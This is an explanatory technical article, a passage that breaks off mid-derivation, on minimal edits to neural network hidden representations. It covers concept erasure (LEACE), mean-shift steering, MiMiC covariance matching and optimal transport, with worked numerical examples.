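# Minimal edits to hidden representations that make one class resemble another

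## What does it mean to edit a hidden representation from one class to another?

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the previous layer's list, and the last layer produces an output, such as a category, a score or, in a language model, a probability for every possible next word. The list a layer computes for an input is that input's hidden representation at that layer. Editing the representation means replacing that list with another and running the remaining layers on the replacement. The network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, don't change.

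One family of edits makes the smallest change that causes the representations of one class of inputs (the source class, such as toxic comments) to resemble those of another (the target class, such as non-toxic comments). Engineers want such edits because they can change a trained model's behavior, such as how often it writes insults, with far less computation than retraining. People who study how models work can use them to test what a model's output depends on. If moving the representation of a woman's biography towards those of men's biographies changes a classifier's output, then the output depended on gender or something correlated with it.

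### Classes as clouds of vectors

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a separate vector for each token at each layer. A sentence of twelve tokens in a model with 26 layers therefore has 312 hidden representations, and getting one vector per sentence at a given layer requires pooling the token vectors. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) averages over the tokens, whereas many earlier methods kept only the last one. *One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) also fits edits on individual tokens. The choice determines which vectors count as members of the class. Most words in a toxic comment are harmless, so counting every token as toxic includes words like "the" and punctuation in the toxic class.

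Each vector can be pictured as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has entries. The toxic sentences in a dataset form one cloud of points and the non-toxic sentences another. The class mean μ, the average of the vectors in a class, is the centre of its cloud. The class covariance, Σ = E[(h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ] for vectors h in the class, describes the cloud's shape. Its diagonal entries measure how much each coordinate varies, and the other entries measure how much two coordinates vary together. Two clouds can share a centre and still differ in shape. In the small language model Gemma-2-2B, Rodríguez and colleagues found that individual coordinates vary by different amounts for toxic and non-toxic sentences.

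The mean and covariance describe a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud completely, but they describe a cloud with several clumps much less well. Toxic comments may form several clumps because, as Makarov points out, they include insults, threats, obscenity and attacks on identity groups.

A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the representation's entries plus a constant, w·h + b, and picks the class by its sign. Its boundary is flat, like a line in two dimensions or a plane in three. Researchers often train such classifiers, called probes, on hidden representations to test whether the representations carry some property. An affine function returns a vector instead of a single number, f(h) = Wh + b, where the matrix W can rotate, stretch or flatten the cloud of representations and b shifts it. Papers often call these functions "linear" too. Many edits in this literature are affine. They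 are easy to fit, and an engineer can often merge them with a neighbouring layer of the network so that they add no computation at run time.

### The smallest change that alters a decision

The idea of a minimal change that flips an outcome entered machine learning partly through the law. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) wanted an explanation that a rejected loan applicant could use without understanding the model. In their example, the applicant learns that the bank would have offered the loan if their income had been £45,000 instead of £30,000. A counterfactual explanation gives the facts that would have had to differ for the model to produce another output. Ideally it changes them as little as possible, describing what philosophers call the closest possible world.

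To compute one, Wachter and colleagues hold the model f fixed and search for a new input x′ that makes the following sum small:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises an output that differs from the desired output y′, and the second penalises distance from the original input x. The procedure gradually raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

The result depends heavily on the choice of distance d. One test used a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score. The method searched for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. With the ordinary squared distance, the search gave the race variable values such as 0.3 and −0.4, although the dataset codes it as 0 or 1. With race restricted to 0 or 1, the search raised one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to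 8.4. Scaling each variable by its spread in the dataset reduced the 8.4 to 2.9.

A counterfactual can describe something impossible, such as a student with a grade average of 8.4, and the same problem arises with images. Adversarial perturbations are changes to a picture, often too slight for a person to notice, that make a classifier assign it to a different class. They fit the definition of a counterfactual very well but explain very little, apparently because the altered picture falls just outside the set of real pictures. Wachter and colleagues conclude that being from a possible world matters at least as much for a counterfactual as being close to the original. This requirement also applies to hidden representations, but it is harder to check there because a person can't recognize an impossible vector of two thousand entries as easily as an impossible grade.

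### Why the change moved inside the network

Unlike a loan application, which has a field for income, a comment has no field for toxicity that can be edited. The search just described also can't move through text in small steps, because nothing lies halfway between two words. Early studies therefore paid people to rewrite the text. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024), these studies instructed experts and crowdworkers to edit as little as possible and keep the text fluent.

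*CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) argues that editing texts by hand is too expensive for large datasets, and that the text generators of the time could not change one concept in a realistic text while preserving everything else. Its running example also shows a difficulty that better generators would not remove. Suppose we want to know how a commentary about one politician would read if it were about another. The topics and the other people mentioned would change, and probably the adjectives too. If an editor deletes only the name, a classifier can probably still work out whom the article is about. *MiMiC* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about gender, which writers also convey in subtler ways than pronouns and first names. *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* (Lemberger and Saillenfest, 2024) observes that it is often unclear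 what a text would be with one attribute changed and all else equal.

Language models have since become fluent rewriters, which resolves part of the complaint from 2021, but they still have trouble keeping their edits minimal. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports an experiment in which frontier models had to edit an input so that their own prediction would flip. They nearly always succeeded, but with edits far larger than necessary. When they were told to make a minimal edit, most of their edits failed to flip the prediction.

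Hidden representations avoid several of these problems. A vector can change by any amount, and distances and averages have exact definitions. A strong language model has also already gathered many of the scattered cues about gender or tone into the vector, which is the reason Singh and colleagues give for editing it instead of the text. Lemberger and Saillenfest add that one can edit the vector even where no sensible edit of the text exists. The edited vector may therefore represent a text that nobody could write. Even if it closely resembles the target class, it may not match what the network would have computed for the changed text. Whether it does is a causal question, in the sense of the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

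### Three senses of "minimal"

Nearly every paper on these edits promises a minimal change, and the word has at least three meanings.

In the simplest definition, a minimal edit is the function f that moves hidden representations h by the smallest average squared distance, E‖f(h) − h‖², among all functions of an allowed kind that meet some condition. The condition can be fairly weak, such as requiring the edited source class to have the same mean as the target class.

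Optimal transport, the mathematics of mapping one distribution onto another with the least total movement, imposes the much stronger condition that the whole source distribution must become the target distribution. The only remaining choice is where each source vector goes. *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as the "least disruptive" transformation that aligns the two.

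A toy example on a line shows how these two senses differ. Let the source class be the points 0 and 10, and the target class 1 and 13. The means are 5 and 7, so adding 2 to both source points matches the means, with an average squared displacement of 4. The edited points, 2 and 12, are less spread out than the target class. The smallest edit that reproduces the target class exactly moves 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, with an average squared displacement of (1 + 9)/2 = 5. Moving 0 to 13 and 10 to 1 would also reproduce it exactly, but the average squared displacement would be 125, and the edit would scramble any other information in the points' positions.

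In the third sense, a minimal edit is the one that disturbs other concepts least. Even a short move can alter sarcasm, for example, if the direction that separates toxic from non-toxic text also encodes it. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026), short for "minimal disturbance steering", switches toxicity to helpfulness in a language model and tests whether sarcasm, creativity, politeness and mathematics are preserved. Its formula still minimises an average squared distance, but the average is over a broad sample of data, so it penalises edits that also move the representations of unrelated text.

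This last aim can conflict with transport. Suppose the toxic comments in a dataset are also shorter than the others and more often about politics. An edit that fully reproduces the non-toxic distribution will change length and topic along with toxicity, as transport requires.

### Erasing, switching and steering

Erasure removes information about a class from the representations. The usual standard is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier can predict the class from the representations better than a constant guess. Switching makes representations of one class resemble those of another. Steering is a broader term for editing representations while a model runs to change its output, and erasure and switching can both be used for it.

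Gaintseva and colleagues compare the simplest versions. Let s be the unit vector pointing from the non-toxic mean towards the toxic mean, with the data centered so that its overall mean is zero.

- Erasure: h − ⟨h, s⟩s deletes the part of h that lies along s.
- Switching: h − 2⟨h, s⟩s reverses that part, so that a vector on the toxic side lands on the other.
- Adding a steering vector: h + αs moves every h by the same amount, where α is the strength. A negative α moves away from toxicity.

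An edit from a source class to a target class works in one direction only. A reversal that works in both directions would also make harmless text toxic, which is undesirable when building a safer chatbot.

Toxicity also shows why erasure may not be enough. An edit can make toxic and non-toxic sentences indistinguishable to every linear classifier by moving the toxic representations onto the non-toxic ones or the other way round. Erasure, as Singh and colleagues note, does not differentiate between source and target. A language model can therefore go on writing insults after the edit. Its later layers still receive the topic, the anger and the preceding words, which may be enough for it to continue in the same vein. If the model had been using the distinction to avoid toxic continuations, erasing it could even make the output more toxic.

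Erasing and switching are nevertheless closely related. Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, shows that an ideal erasing function contains a switching function. If f₁ reversibly maps toxic representations to a neutral distribution, and f₂ reversibly maps non-toxic ones to the same distribution, then applying f₁ and undoing f₂, written f₂⁻¹(f₁(h)), turns a toxic representation h into a non-toxic one.

### From CausaLM to optimal transport

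*CausaLM*, which first appeared in 2020, predates most of this vocabulary. Feder and colleagues took BERT, a text encoder, and trained a copy of it further with two additional classifiers attached. This training adjusted the copy's weights to make one classifier fail at predicting the concept under study, such as the presence of adjectives, and the other succeed at predicting a "control concept", such as the politician under discussion. The researchers then compared a sentiment classifier built on the original BERT with one built on the altered copy by summing the absolute differences between their class probabilities for each test text and averaging over the texts. If three probabilities move from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the difference for that text is 0.6.

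This method is what was later called erasure. Strictly speaking, it isn't an edit, because it retrains the network. Its counterfactual is a text in which the concept plays no part, whereas switching the concept would give it the opposite value. But its use of control concepts anticipated the third sense of "minimal" by several years.

Linear erasure replaced retraining with a projection, an affine function that removes variation in the representations along a few directions. Saillenfest traces the method's development from INLP (2020) through RLACE (2022) to LEACE (2023), which gives a formula for the smallest affine edit that achieves linear guardedness. Representations are linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict the class from them better than a constant guess can.

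In February 2024, Singh and colleagues turned from erasing class information to changing representations in one direction, from a source class to a target class. Their paper, first titled *MiMiC* (for "minimally modified counterfactuals") and later *Representation Surgery*, treats the mean shift as the simplest case. This shift adds the difference between the two class means to every source vector. The paper then extends the edit to match the covariance too. Lemberger and Saillenfest used a different method that year. They keep the part of the vector that doesn't help a linear classifier identify the class, and predict the rest from it using texts of the target class.

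Later methods draw mostly on optimal transport. In October 2024 Rodríguez and colleagues, at Apple, gave each coordinate its own transport map, with a strength from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map). Abdullaev and colleagues divide each class into clusters and transport between the clusters. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also specifies the path a representation takes from one class to the other. These methods all add complexity to the mean shift, and in October 2026 Makarov examined how much of a clustered map's effect still comes from the plain difference of means.

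## What is the smallest edit that changes what a linear classifier sees?

Take one hidden representation h and one linear classifier that assigns h to the source class when its score, w·h + b, is positive. The smallest change that brings h to the boundary between the classes, where the score is zero, is

−(w·h + b) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the squared length of w. A change d brings the score to zero only if w·d = −(w·h + b). Any such d has a part along w and a part at right angles to w. The second part has no effect on the score and only makes d longer, so the smallest change leaves it out and runs straight along w. *Where Paths Split* (2026), which concerns control over how language models reason about moral questions, derives the same formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard device for minimising one quantity while holding another fixed.

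Suppose w = (3, 4), b = −5 and h = (3, 4). The score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, and ‖w‖² is 25. The change is −(20/25)(3, 4) = (−2.4, −3.2), which has length 4 and gives h′ = (0.6, 0.8). The new score is 1.8 + 3.2 − 5 = 0.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, used this formula to find adversarial perturbations of images. Deep image classifiers aren't linear, so their method approximates the classifier by a linear one near the current image, takes the step above, and repeats until the predicted class changes. Since the formula stops at the boundary, they lengthen the final change by 2% to cross it. In the example, that gives (0.552, 0.736), with a score of −0.4. For GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs, the changes averaged about 0.2% of the image vector's length.

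The same step works on hidden representations. In *LiSeCo*, Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024) train a toxicity probe at each layer of a language model and edit a vector only when the probe's estimated probability of toxicity exceeds a chosen threshold p. The edit moves the vector until its score is ln(p/(1 − p)). A threshold of 0.5 gives a target score of zero, the ordinary boundary. A threshold of 0.1 gives about −2.2, so the vector in the example would move 4.44 units instead of 4. The formula guarantees the probe's score for the edited vector, but Cheng and Amo Alonso treat the claim that the model then writes less toxic text as a hypothesis to test.

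### What other classifiers still see

A second classifier, with weights (4, 3) and constant −4, also gives the original h a score of 20. It gives h′ a score of 0.8, so it still assigns the edited vector to the source class. The edit would not change the score from a classifier whose weights are at right angles to w.

The same thing happens with whole classes. Suppose the class means differ by (3, 4) and the classifier uses only the first coordinate. Moving every vector to the classifier's boundary gives them all the same first coordinate, but the means still differ by 4 in the second, and a new classifier can use that difference. INLP, the 2020 erasure method, addresses this by repeatedly training a classifier and projecting out its direction, with each new classifier trained on what remains.

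The boundary edit also depends on how the researcher fitted w, and an accurate classifier can supply a direction that is useless for editing. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) fitted linear probes that read people's birth years from the hidden representations of the language model Llama-2-7B. They then replaced the component of one person's vector along the probe's direction with another person's. If the model used that direction, its prediction of the first person's birth decade should have moved towards the second person's. With an ordinary least-squares probe, the mean squared error against the second person's decade was 13.7, the same as with no edit, although this probe fitted the birth years better than any alternative they tried. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gave a probe that fitted worse but cut the error to 7.1.

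Their explanation starts from the formula for the probe's weight along each principal direction of the cloud:

weight = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples. With λ = 0, a direction in which the representations hardly vary can receive a very large weight from a tiny chance correlation. Increasing λ removes this effect, and in the limit w points along the covariance between the representation and the target. (The best λ for steering Llama-2-7B was short of that limit.) These experiments used numerical targets, but the algebra carries over to a class label coded as 0 or 1. The covariance is then p(1 − p)δ, where p is the share of vectors in one class and δ is the difference between the class means, as Nora Belrose shows in EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, a 2023 post on that research group's blog. The difference between the means turns out to be the quantity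 that matters for defeating every linear classifier at once.

### When no linear classifier can find the class

Representations linearly guard a class if no linear classifier can predict it from them with lower expected loss than the best constant prediction. This must hold for every convex loss, where a loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error or the logistic loss used to train most probes.

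Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this holds exactly when all classes have the same mean. Equivalently, every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the label.

The proof for two classes is short in both directions. Suppose the class means are equal. Because the loss is convex, a linear classifier's average loss on each class is at least its loss at the class mean. Both means get the same score, so predicting that score for every input does at least as well. Now suppose the means differ by δ. Under squared error, the best constant prediction is the class share p. Adding εt to it, where t = δ·(h − μ) and μ is the overall mean, changes the expected loss by −2ε·Cov(t, z) + ε²·Var(t), where z is the label. The covariance is p(1 − p)‖δ‖², which is positive, so a small enough positive ε lowers the loss and the class isn't guarded.

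"Better than a constant guess" therefore refers to loss, and a linear classifier can still beat a constant guess on accuracy. For example, if one class consists of the points −1 and 1 on a line and the other of −3 and 3, both means are zero, so the class is linearly guarded. But a threshold at 2 classifies three of the four points correctly, and a nonlinear rule that uses the distance from zero gets all four. Making the means equal prevents ordinary training of a linear probe from learning the class, but it doesn't remove all information about the class.

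### LEACE

Setting every vector to zero would guard every concept and destroy everything else in the representations. LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", is the affine function that makes the class means equal at the lowest average squared change. The following statement is the one Gaintseva and colleagues give, with Σ for the covariance of all the vectors together and C for the covariance between the vectors and the label:

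f(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ), where W = (Σ^½)⁺ and P = (WC)(WC)⁺

The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which acts as the ordinary inverse wherever the data vary and returns zero where they don't. The formula works from right to left:

1. h − μ measures the vector's position from the overall mean.
2. W whitens the data. It rescales the cloud along its principal directions so that it varies equally in all of them.
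3. P is an orthogonal projection. It keeps only the part of the whitened vector that lies along the direction in which the whitened class means differ (or the several directions, if there are more than two classes).
4. W⁺ undoes the whitening, and the edit subtracts the result from h.

*Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) has Σ^½ where W should be. This looks like a slip, since multiplying by Σ^½ exaggerates the differences in spread that whitening is meant to remove.

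With two classes and an invertible Σ, the formula reduces to

f(h) = h − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

and this version follows from the single-vector problem at the start. Write the edit as h − M(h − μ) for some matrix M. The edited means are equal only if Mδ = δ. Each row m of M determines the change in one coordinate, must satisfy the single linear condition that m·δ equals that coordinate of δ, and contributes mᵀΣm to the average squared change. So each row is again the smallest vector that meets one linear condition, except that Σ now enters into the measure of length. The solution for each row is a multiple of Σ⁻¹δ, and stacking the rows gives the formula.

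LEACE moves vectors along δ by an amount that depends on their component along Σ⁻¹δ. This is an oblique projection; an orthogonal projection uses the same direction for both. Suppose the mean difference is (3, 4), the classes are equally large, and within each class the coordinates are uncorrelated, with variance 1 in the first and 9 in the second. The second coordinate is a noisy indicator of the class, so LEACE weights the two coordinates 27 to 4. Its average squared change is 8.57. The orthogonal projection that deletes the component along (3, 4) also makes the means equal, but its average squared change is 12.37 because it removes a lot of variation unrelated to the class. Gaintseva and colleagues prove that this deletion, the common way to "subtract a concept" from a language model, is optimal when the data are standardized, with zero mean and identity covariance.

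LEACE also removes few dimensions. P keeps only the directions in which the whitened class means differ, and the means of k classes can differ in at most k − 1 directions. For two classes, LEACE therefore removes one dimension in a single step, whereas INLP trains one classifier after another.

### Moving only the source class

LEACE applies the same function to every vector, toxic or not, but an edit for steering usually has to leave the target class unchanged. Singh and colleagues therefore consider functions that apply an affine map to source vectors and return target vectors as they are. Of these functions, the mean shift makes the class means equal with the smallest average squared change. It maps each source vector h to f(h) = h + δ, where δ now denotes the target mean minus the source mean.

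They prove it with Lagrange multipliers, but there is a shorter argument. Let d = f(h) − h be the displacement of a source vector. The target mean can't move, so the source mean has to travel the whole way, and the average of d must be δ whatever f is. The average of a squared length splits into two parts:

E‖d‖² = ‖E d‖² + E‖d − E d‖² = ‖δ‖² + E‖d − δ‖²

The last term is never negative, so the average squared displacement is at least ‖δ‖². It equals ‖δ‖² only if every source vector moves by exactly δ. The argument doesn't require f to be affine, so no nonlinear function could match the means with a smaller average squared displacement.

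This result justified something engineers were already doing. Before 2024, they commonly added a difference of means to a model's hidden representations, mostly because it worked.

The optimal matrix A in the affine map is unique unless the source covariance Σₛ is singular, meaning that the source vectors don't vary at all in some directions. Singh and colleagues derive the condition AΣₛ = Σₛ. If Σₛ is invertible, A must be the identity. If it isn't, A can transform the directions without variation in any way, provided the constant term compensates. All these solutions move the source vectors used for fitting by the same δ and can differ only on new vectors outside the space those examples span. Singularity is common in practice. For example, 500 toxic sentences can't vary in every direction of a 2,000-dimensional space. Singh (2025), in *Theoretical and Empirical Advances in Steering Neural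 Language Models*, reports encountering singularity with small datasets and adding a small number to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Covariance matching needs this fix because it uses the inverse. The mean shift doesn't, because it takes A to be the identity and never computes an inverse.

### Why the cheaper edit does a different job

Suppose two equally large classes each have identity covariance, with the source mean at (0, 0) and the target mean at (3, 4), a distance of 5. The mean shift moves each source vector by 5 and leaves the target vectors unchanged, so its average squared change over all vectors is 25/2 = 12.5. LEACE removes each vector's deviation from the overall mean, (1.5, 2), along the line joining the class means. The gap between the classes contributes 2.5² = 6.25 to the average square of that deviation, and the variation within them contributes 1, so LEACE's average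 squared change is 7.25.

Both edits leave the classes linearly guarded, and LEACE changes the vectors much less here, but the mean shift better suits an engineer who wants less toxic text. LEACE moves the source and target classes to a midpoint, so the network's later layers, which have not been retrained, receive an input that favours neither class. If a later layer separates the classes halfway between their means, LEACE puts every vector exactly on its boundary. The mean shift puts about 99.4% of source vectors on the target side if the classes are Gaussian, the same proportion as for real target vectors.

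LEACE doesn't always make the smaller edit, either. If only a tenth of the vectors are toxic, the average edit size is 2.5 for the mean shift and 3.25 for LEACE, because LEACE also removes variation among the nontoxic vectors. In this example, the mean shift is smaller whenever toxic vectors make up less than a fifth of the data.

The mean shift does require knowing which vectors belong to the source class. Adding δ to every vector would move both means equally and leave the gap between them as wide as before. Belrose's blog post, which Singh and colleagues cite as concurrent work, finds the cheapest way to reach linear guardedness when the label of every vector is known and both classes may move. Each vector moves along the line between the means by an amount that depends only on its class. With equal classes, each one travels half the distance, at a cost of 6.25 in the example:

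| Edit | Source vectors | Target vectors | Needs the label | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | Move by δ | Stay | Yes | 12.5 |
| LEACE | Lose their variation along δ | Lose their variation along δ | No | 7.25 |
| Erasure with known labels | Move by δ/2 | Move by −δ/2 | Yes | 6.25 |

LEACE's edit is larger by 1 than the edit made by erasure with known labels. The difference is the within-class variation that LEACE has to remove because it doesn't have the labels.

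EleutherAI warns that an edit that uses the class label can make the class easier for a nonlinear classifier to detect. In preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on the edited data often identified the class better than networks trained on the original data. The mean shift can have the same effect. Suppose a coordinate is always 0 or 1, and equals 1 for a quarter of source vectors and three quarters of target vectors. If the classes are the same size, the best guess from this coordinate is right 75% of the time. The shift adds 0.5, the difference between the means, to every source value, so the source values become 0.5 and 1.5 while the target values remain 0 and 1. The means now match, but a classifier can identify the class every time by checking whether the value is a whole number. LEACE can't add information in this way because its output depends only on the input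 vector.

EleutherAI suspects that label-dependent edits are most useful on a frozen network, which cannot learn such artifacts. The mean shift also doesn't change the shape of the source class's distribution, so any difference in spread between the classes remains. Singh and colleagues therefore went on to match the covariance as well.

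## What does matching the spread of the target class add?

After the mean shift, the classes can still differ in spread, and that difference can be enough to reveal the class. For example, the source vectors might follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0, 1), on one coordinate, while the target vectors follow N(3, 4). After the shift, the source vectors follow N(3, 1). No linear classifier can now learn the class, but the standard deviation of the target values is still twice that of the source values. If the classes are equally common, a classifier that guesses "source" for every value within 1.36 of the mean and "target" for the rest is right 66% of the time. These differences add up over coordinates, so with twenty independent coordinates like this one, a threshold on the squared distance from the mean is right about 98% of the time.

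The later layers of a network are nonlinear, so they could also respond to a difference in spread between the classes. Singh and colleagues remove this difference with the smallest edit that gives the source class the same mean and covariance as the target class.

### The MiMiC map

On a single coordinate, the solution is to shift and stretch:

T(x) = μₜ + (σₜ/σₛ)(x − μₛ)

Here μₛ and μₜ are the source and target means, and σₛ and σₜ are the standard deviations. In the example, T(x) = 3 + 2x sends −1, 0 and 1 to 1, 3 and 5. Each value moves by 3 + x, so the average squared change is 9 + 1 = 10, compared with 9 for the mean shift. The stretch also moves a source value of −4 to −5, away from the target mean, because the lowest source values have to become the lowest target values.

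With many coordinates, the ratio of standard deviations becomes a matrix. Singh and colleagues call the resulting edit MiMiC:

f(h) = Ah + b, where A = Σₛ^(−½) (Σₛ^½ Σₜ Σₛ^½)^½ Σₛ^(−½) and b = μₜ − Aμₛ

Σₛ and Σₜ are the covariances of the source and target classes. Σ^½ is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is Σ, and Σ^(−½) is the inverse of Σ^½. The constant b ensures that the source mean maps to the target mean.

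Multiplying vectors with covariance Σ by a matrix M gives them covariance MΣMᵀ. We can apply this rule to each factor of A, from right to left. The first factor, Σₛ^(−½), whitens the source vectors, giving them variance 1 in every direction. The middle factor then changes their covariance to Σₛ^½ Σₜ Σₛ^½. The last factor, Σₛ^(−½), cancels the Σₛ^½ on each side, leaving covariance Σₜ.

A simpler method also produces covariance Σₜ, which is to whiten the cloud and then multiply by Σₜ^½. The whitened cloud has the same covariance after any rotation R, so every matrix Σₜ^½ R Σₛ^(−½) meets the condition, and there are usually infinitely many of them. In one dimension, the only alternative is a reflection. For example, the function 3 − 2x also turns N(0, 1) into N(3, 4), but its average squared change is 18.

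Here is a case in two dimensions. Both classes have mean zero, the source covariance is the identity, and the target covariance is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The mean shift does nothing here, because the means already agree. MiMiC's matrix is the square root of the target covariance:

A ≈ [[1.366, 0.366], [0.366, 1.366]]

The minimal edit leaves the vector (1, −1) unchanged, since both classes have variance 1 in that direction. It sends (1, 1) to about (1.73, 1.73), because the target variance along that diagonal is 3 and √3 ≈ 1.73. The average squared change is 0.54, compared with 0.72 for the matrix [[1.414, 0], [0.707, 1.225]], which produces the same covariance. An edit that treated each coordinate separately, as Rodríguez and colleagues' does, would multiply both coordinates by √2 and leave them uncorrelated.

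The second matrix above shows that the two conditions do not determine the map on their own, contrary to a remark by Singh and colleagues at the end of their proof. If the conditions did, the aim of a small change would be irrelevant. They determine a single map only if A must also be symmetric with positive eigenvalues. Showing that this map makes the smallest change requires a further argument, which comes from optimal transport.

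### Optimal transport

Optimal transport is the problem of moving one distribution of mass onto another with the least effort. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (Peyré, 2025) starts with piles of mass at separate points. A coupling is a table that lists how much mass goes from each source point to each target point. Its entries can't be negative, each row must add up to the mass at its source point, and each column to the mass its target point should receive.

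In the earlier toy example, each of the source points 0 and 10 and the target points 1 and 13 holds half of its class. Every coupling between the two classes has this form, with s anywhere from 0 to ½:

| | To 1 | To 13 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 | s | ½ − s |
| From 10 | ½ − s | s |

Moving mass is usually scored by the squared distance it travels, which here is 1 from 0 to 1, 169 from 0 to 13, 81 from 10 to 1 and 9 from 10 to 13. Multiplying each entry by its squared distance and adding the results gives a total of 125 − 240s. The smallest possible total is 5, at s = ½, which is the edit found earlier. Splitting the mass evenly regardless of where it comes from (s = ¼) gives 65. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the square root of the smallest possible total, here √5 or about 2.24.

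Gaspard Monge's original problem, posed in 1781, was to find a function that sends each source point to a single target point. Such a function may not exist. For example, if the source class has one point and the target class has two, the source point has to be split between them. Leonid Kantorovich allowed this splitting. As Peyré explains, at least one coupling then always exists, and finding the best one becomes a linear program, which computers solve reliably.

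However, a coupling between two datasets only maps the toxic sentences already in the dataset, but an edit must also work on new sentences. For Gaussian classes, there is a formula that maps any vector.

### The Gaussian case

Suppose some coupling sends each source vector h to a vector y, and that the y's have the target mean and covariance. Let K be the matrix of covariances between the coordinates of h and those of y, and write tr for the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Expanding the square gives

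E‖h − y‖² = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + tr Σₛ + tr Σₜ − 2 tr K

Only the last term depends on the coupling, so the smallest edit comes from the coupling that makes each coordinate vary as closely as possible with its new value.

On a line, K equals the correlation times σₛσₜ, and a correlation can't exceed 1. So the cost is at least (μₛ − μₜ)² + (σₛ − σₜ)², which is 10 in the first example. Bhatia, Jain and Lim (2017), in *On the Bures-Wasserstein distance between positive definite matrices*, give the general version. K always has the form Σₛ^½ R Σₜ^½, where R is a matrix that never lengthens a vector, the counterpart of a correlation of at most 1. The trace of K is then the trace of RX, with X = Σₜ^½ Σₛ^½. Any such X factors into a rotation (possibly with a reflection) V times the symmetric matrix

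M = (Σₛ^½ Σₜ Σₛ^½)^½

so tr K = tr(RVM). RV never lengthens a vector either. If we use the principal directions of M as axes, the diagonal entries of RV are at most 1, so the trace of RVM is at most the trace of M. No coupling can therefore cost less than

‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + tr Σₛ + tr Σₜ − 2 tr (Σₛ^½ Σₜ Σₛ^½)^½

MiMiC reaches the bound because M is also the middle factor of its matrix A. For this edit K = ΣₛA, which has the same trace as Σₛ^½ A Σₛ^½. The outer factors of A cancel with the Σₛ^½ on each side and leave M, so K and M have the same trace.

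The three trace terms together equal the squared Bures distance between the two covariances. If the two clouds have the same principal directions, this is the sum of the squared differences between their standard deviations along those directions. In the two-dimensional example, it is (√3 − 1)² ≈ 0.54.

Only the last step requires the classes to be Gaussian. An affine function of a Gaussian is also Gaussian, and a Gaussian is determined by its mean and covariance. If both classes are Gaussian, MiMiC therefore reproduces the whole target distribution, and since no coupling has a smaller mean squared distance, it is the optimal transport map. The squared Wasserstein distance is the squared distance between the means plus the squared Bures distance. Peyré derives the same map from Yann Brenier's theorem that a map is optimal if it is the gradient of a convex function. For an affine map, this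 means that A must be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues, which rules out 3 − 2x and the second matrix above.

If the covariances are equal, A is the identity and MiMiC reduces to the mean shift. Abdullaev and colleagues interpret steering with a difference of means as optimal transport under the assumption that the two classes have the same shape.

### When the classes aren't Gaussian

For any data with invertible covariances, MiMiC still matches the mean and covariance exactly. It is also still the smallest edit that does so, because the lower bound depends only on the means and covariances. As with the mean shift, the comparison includes nonlinear functions.

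MiMiC's map may not match the full distributions. *Concentration bounds for linear Monge mapping estimation and optimal transport domain adaptation* (Flamary, Lounici and Ferrari, 2019) shows that the map is the exact optimal transport if the target distribution is a stretched and shifted copy of the source, whatever the source's shape, and the stretch is symmetric with positive eigenvalues. The toy classes have standard deviations of 5 and 6, so the map is 7 + 1.2(x − 5). It sends 0 to 1 and 10 to 13, as the best coupling does. The mean squared distance moved is 5, of which 4 comes from the difference in means and 1 from the difference in spread.

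Suppose the source values are −1 and 1, equally often, and the target values follow N(0, 1). Both classes have mean 0 and variance 1, so MiMiC changes nothing, and a classifier can still identify the source class by checking whether a value is exactly −1 or 1. The formula with means and covariances gives zero, but in general it is only a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein distance, which here is about 0.40. No function of the source values alone could make the distributions match, since a function can't turn two points into a normal distribution. The problem is milder when toxic comments form several clusters, and Abdullaev and colleagues address it by modelling each class as a mixture of Gaussians.

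### Bias by neighbours

Singh and colleagues prove one more property of MiMiC, which concerns a known weakness of linear erasure. In *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg examined word embeddings, fixed vectors for single words, after two methods had supposedly removed their gender bias. The 1,000 most biased words still clustered by gender. Gonen and Goldberg therefore proposed measuring a word's bias as the percentage of male-biased or female-biased words among its k nearest neighbours. For names of professions, the number of male-biased neighbours still correlated with the original bias after both methods.

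Counting neighbours is hard to analyse mathematically, so Singh and colleagues define an average version. Draw two independent vectors h and h′ from the source class and one vector g from the target class. The expected bias by neighbours is

B = | E‖h − h′‖² − E‖h − g‖² |

If B is zero, source vectors are on average as far from each other as they are from target vectors.

The proof that MiMiC makes B zero needs one fact. For two independent random vectors, the expected squared distance is the squared distance between their means plus the traces of both covariances. So

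E‖h − h′‖² = 2 tr Σₛ

E‖h − g‖² = ‖μₛ − μₜ‖² + tr Σₛ + tr Σₜ

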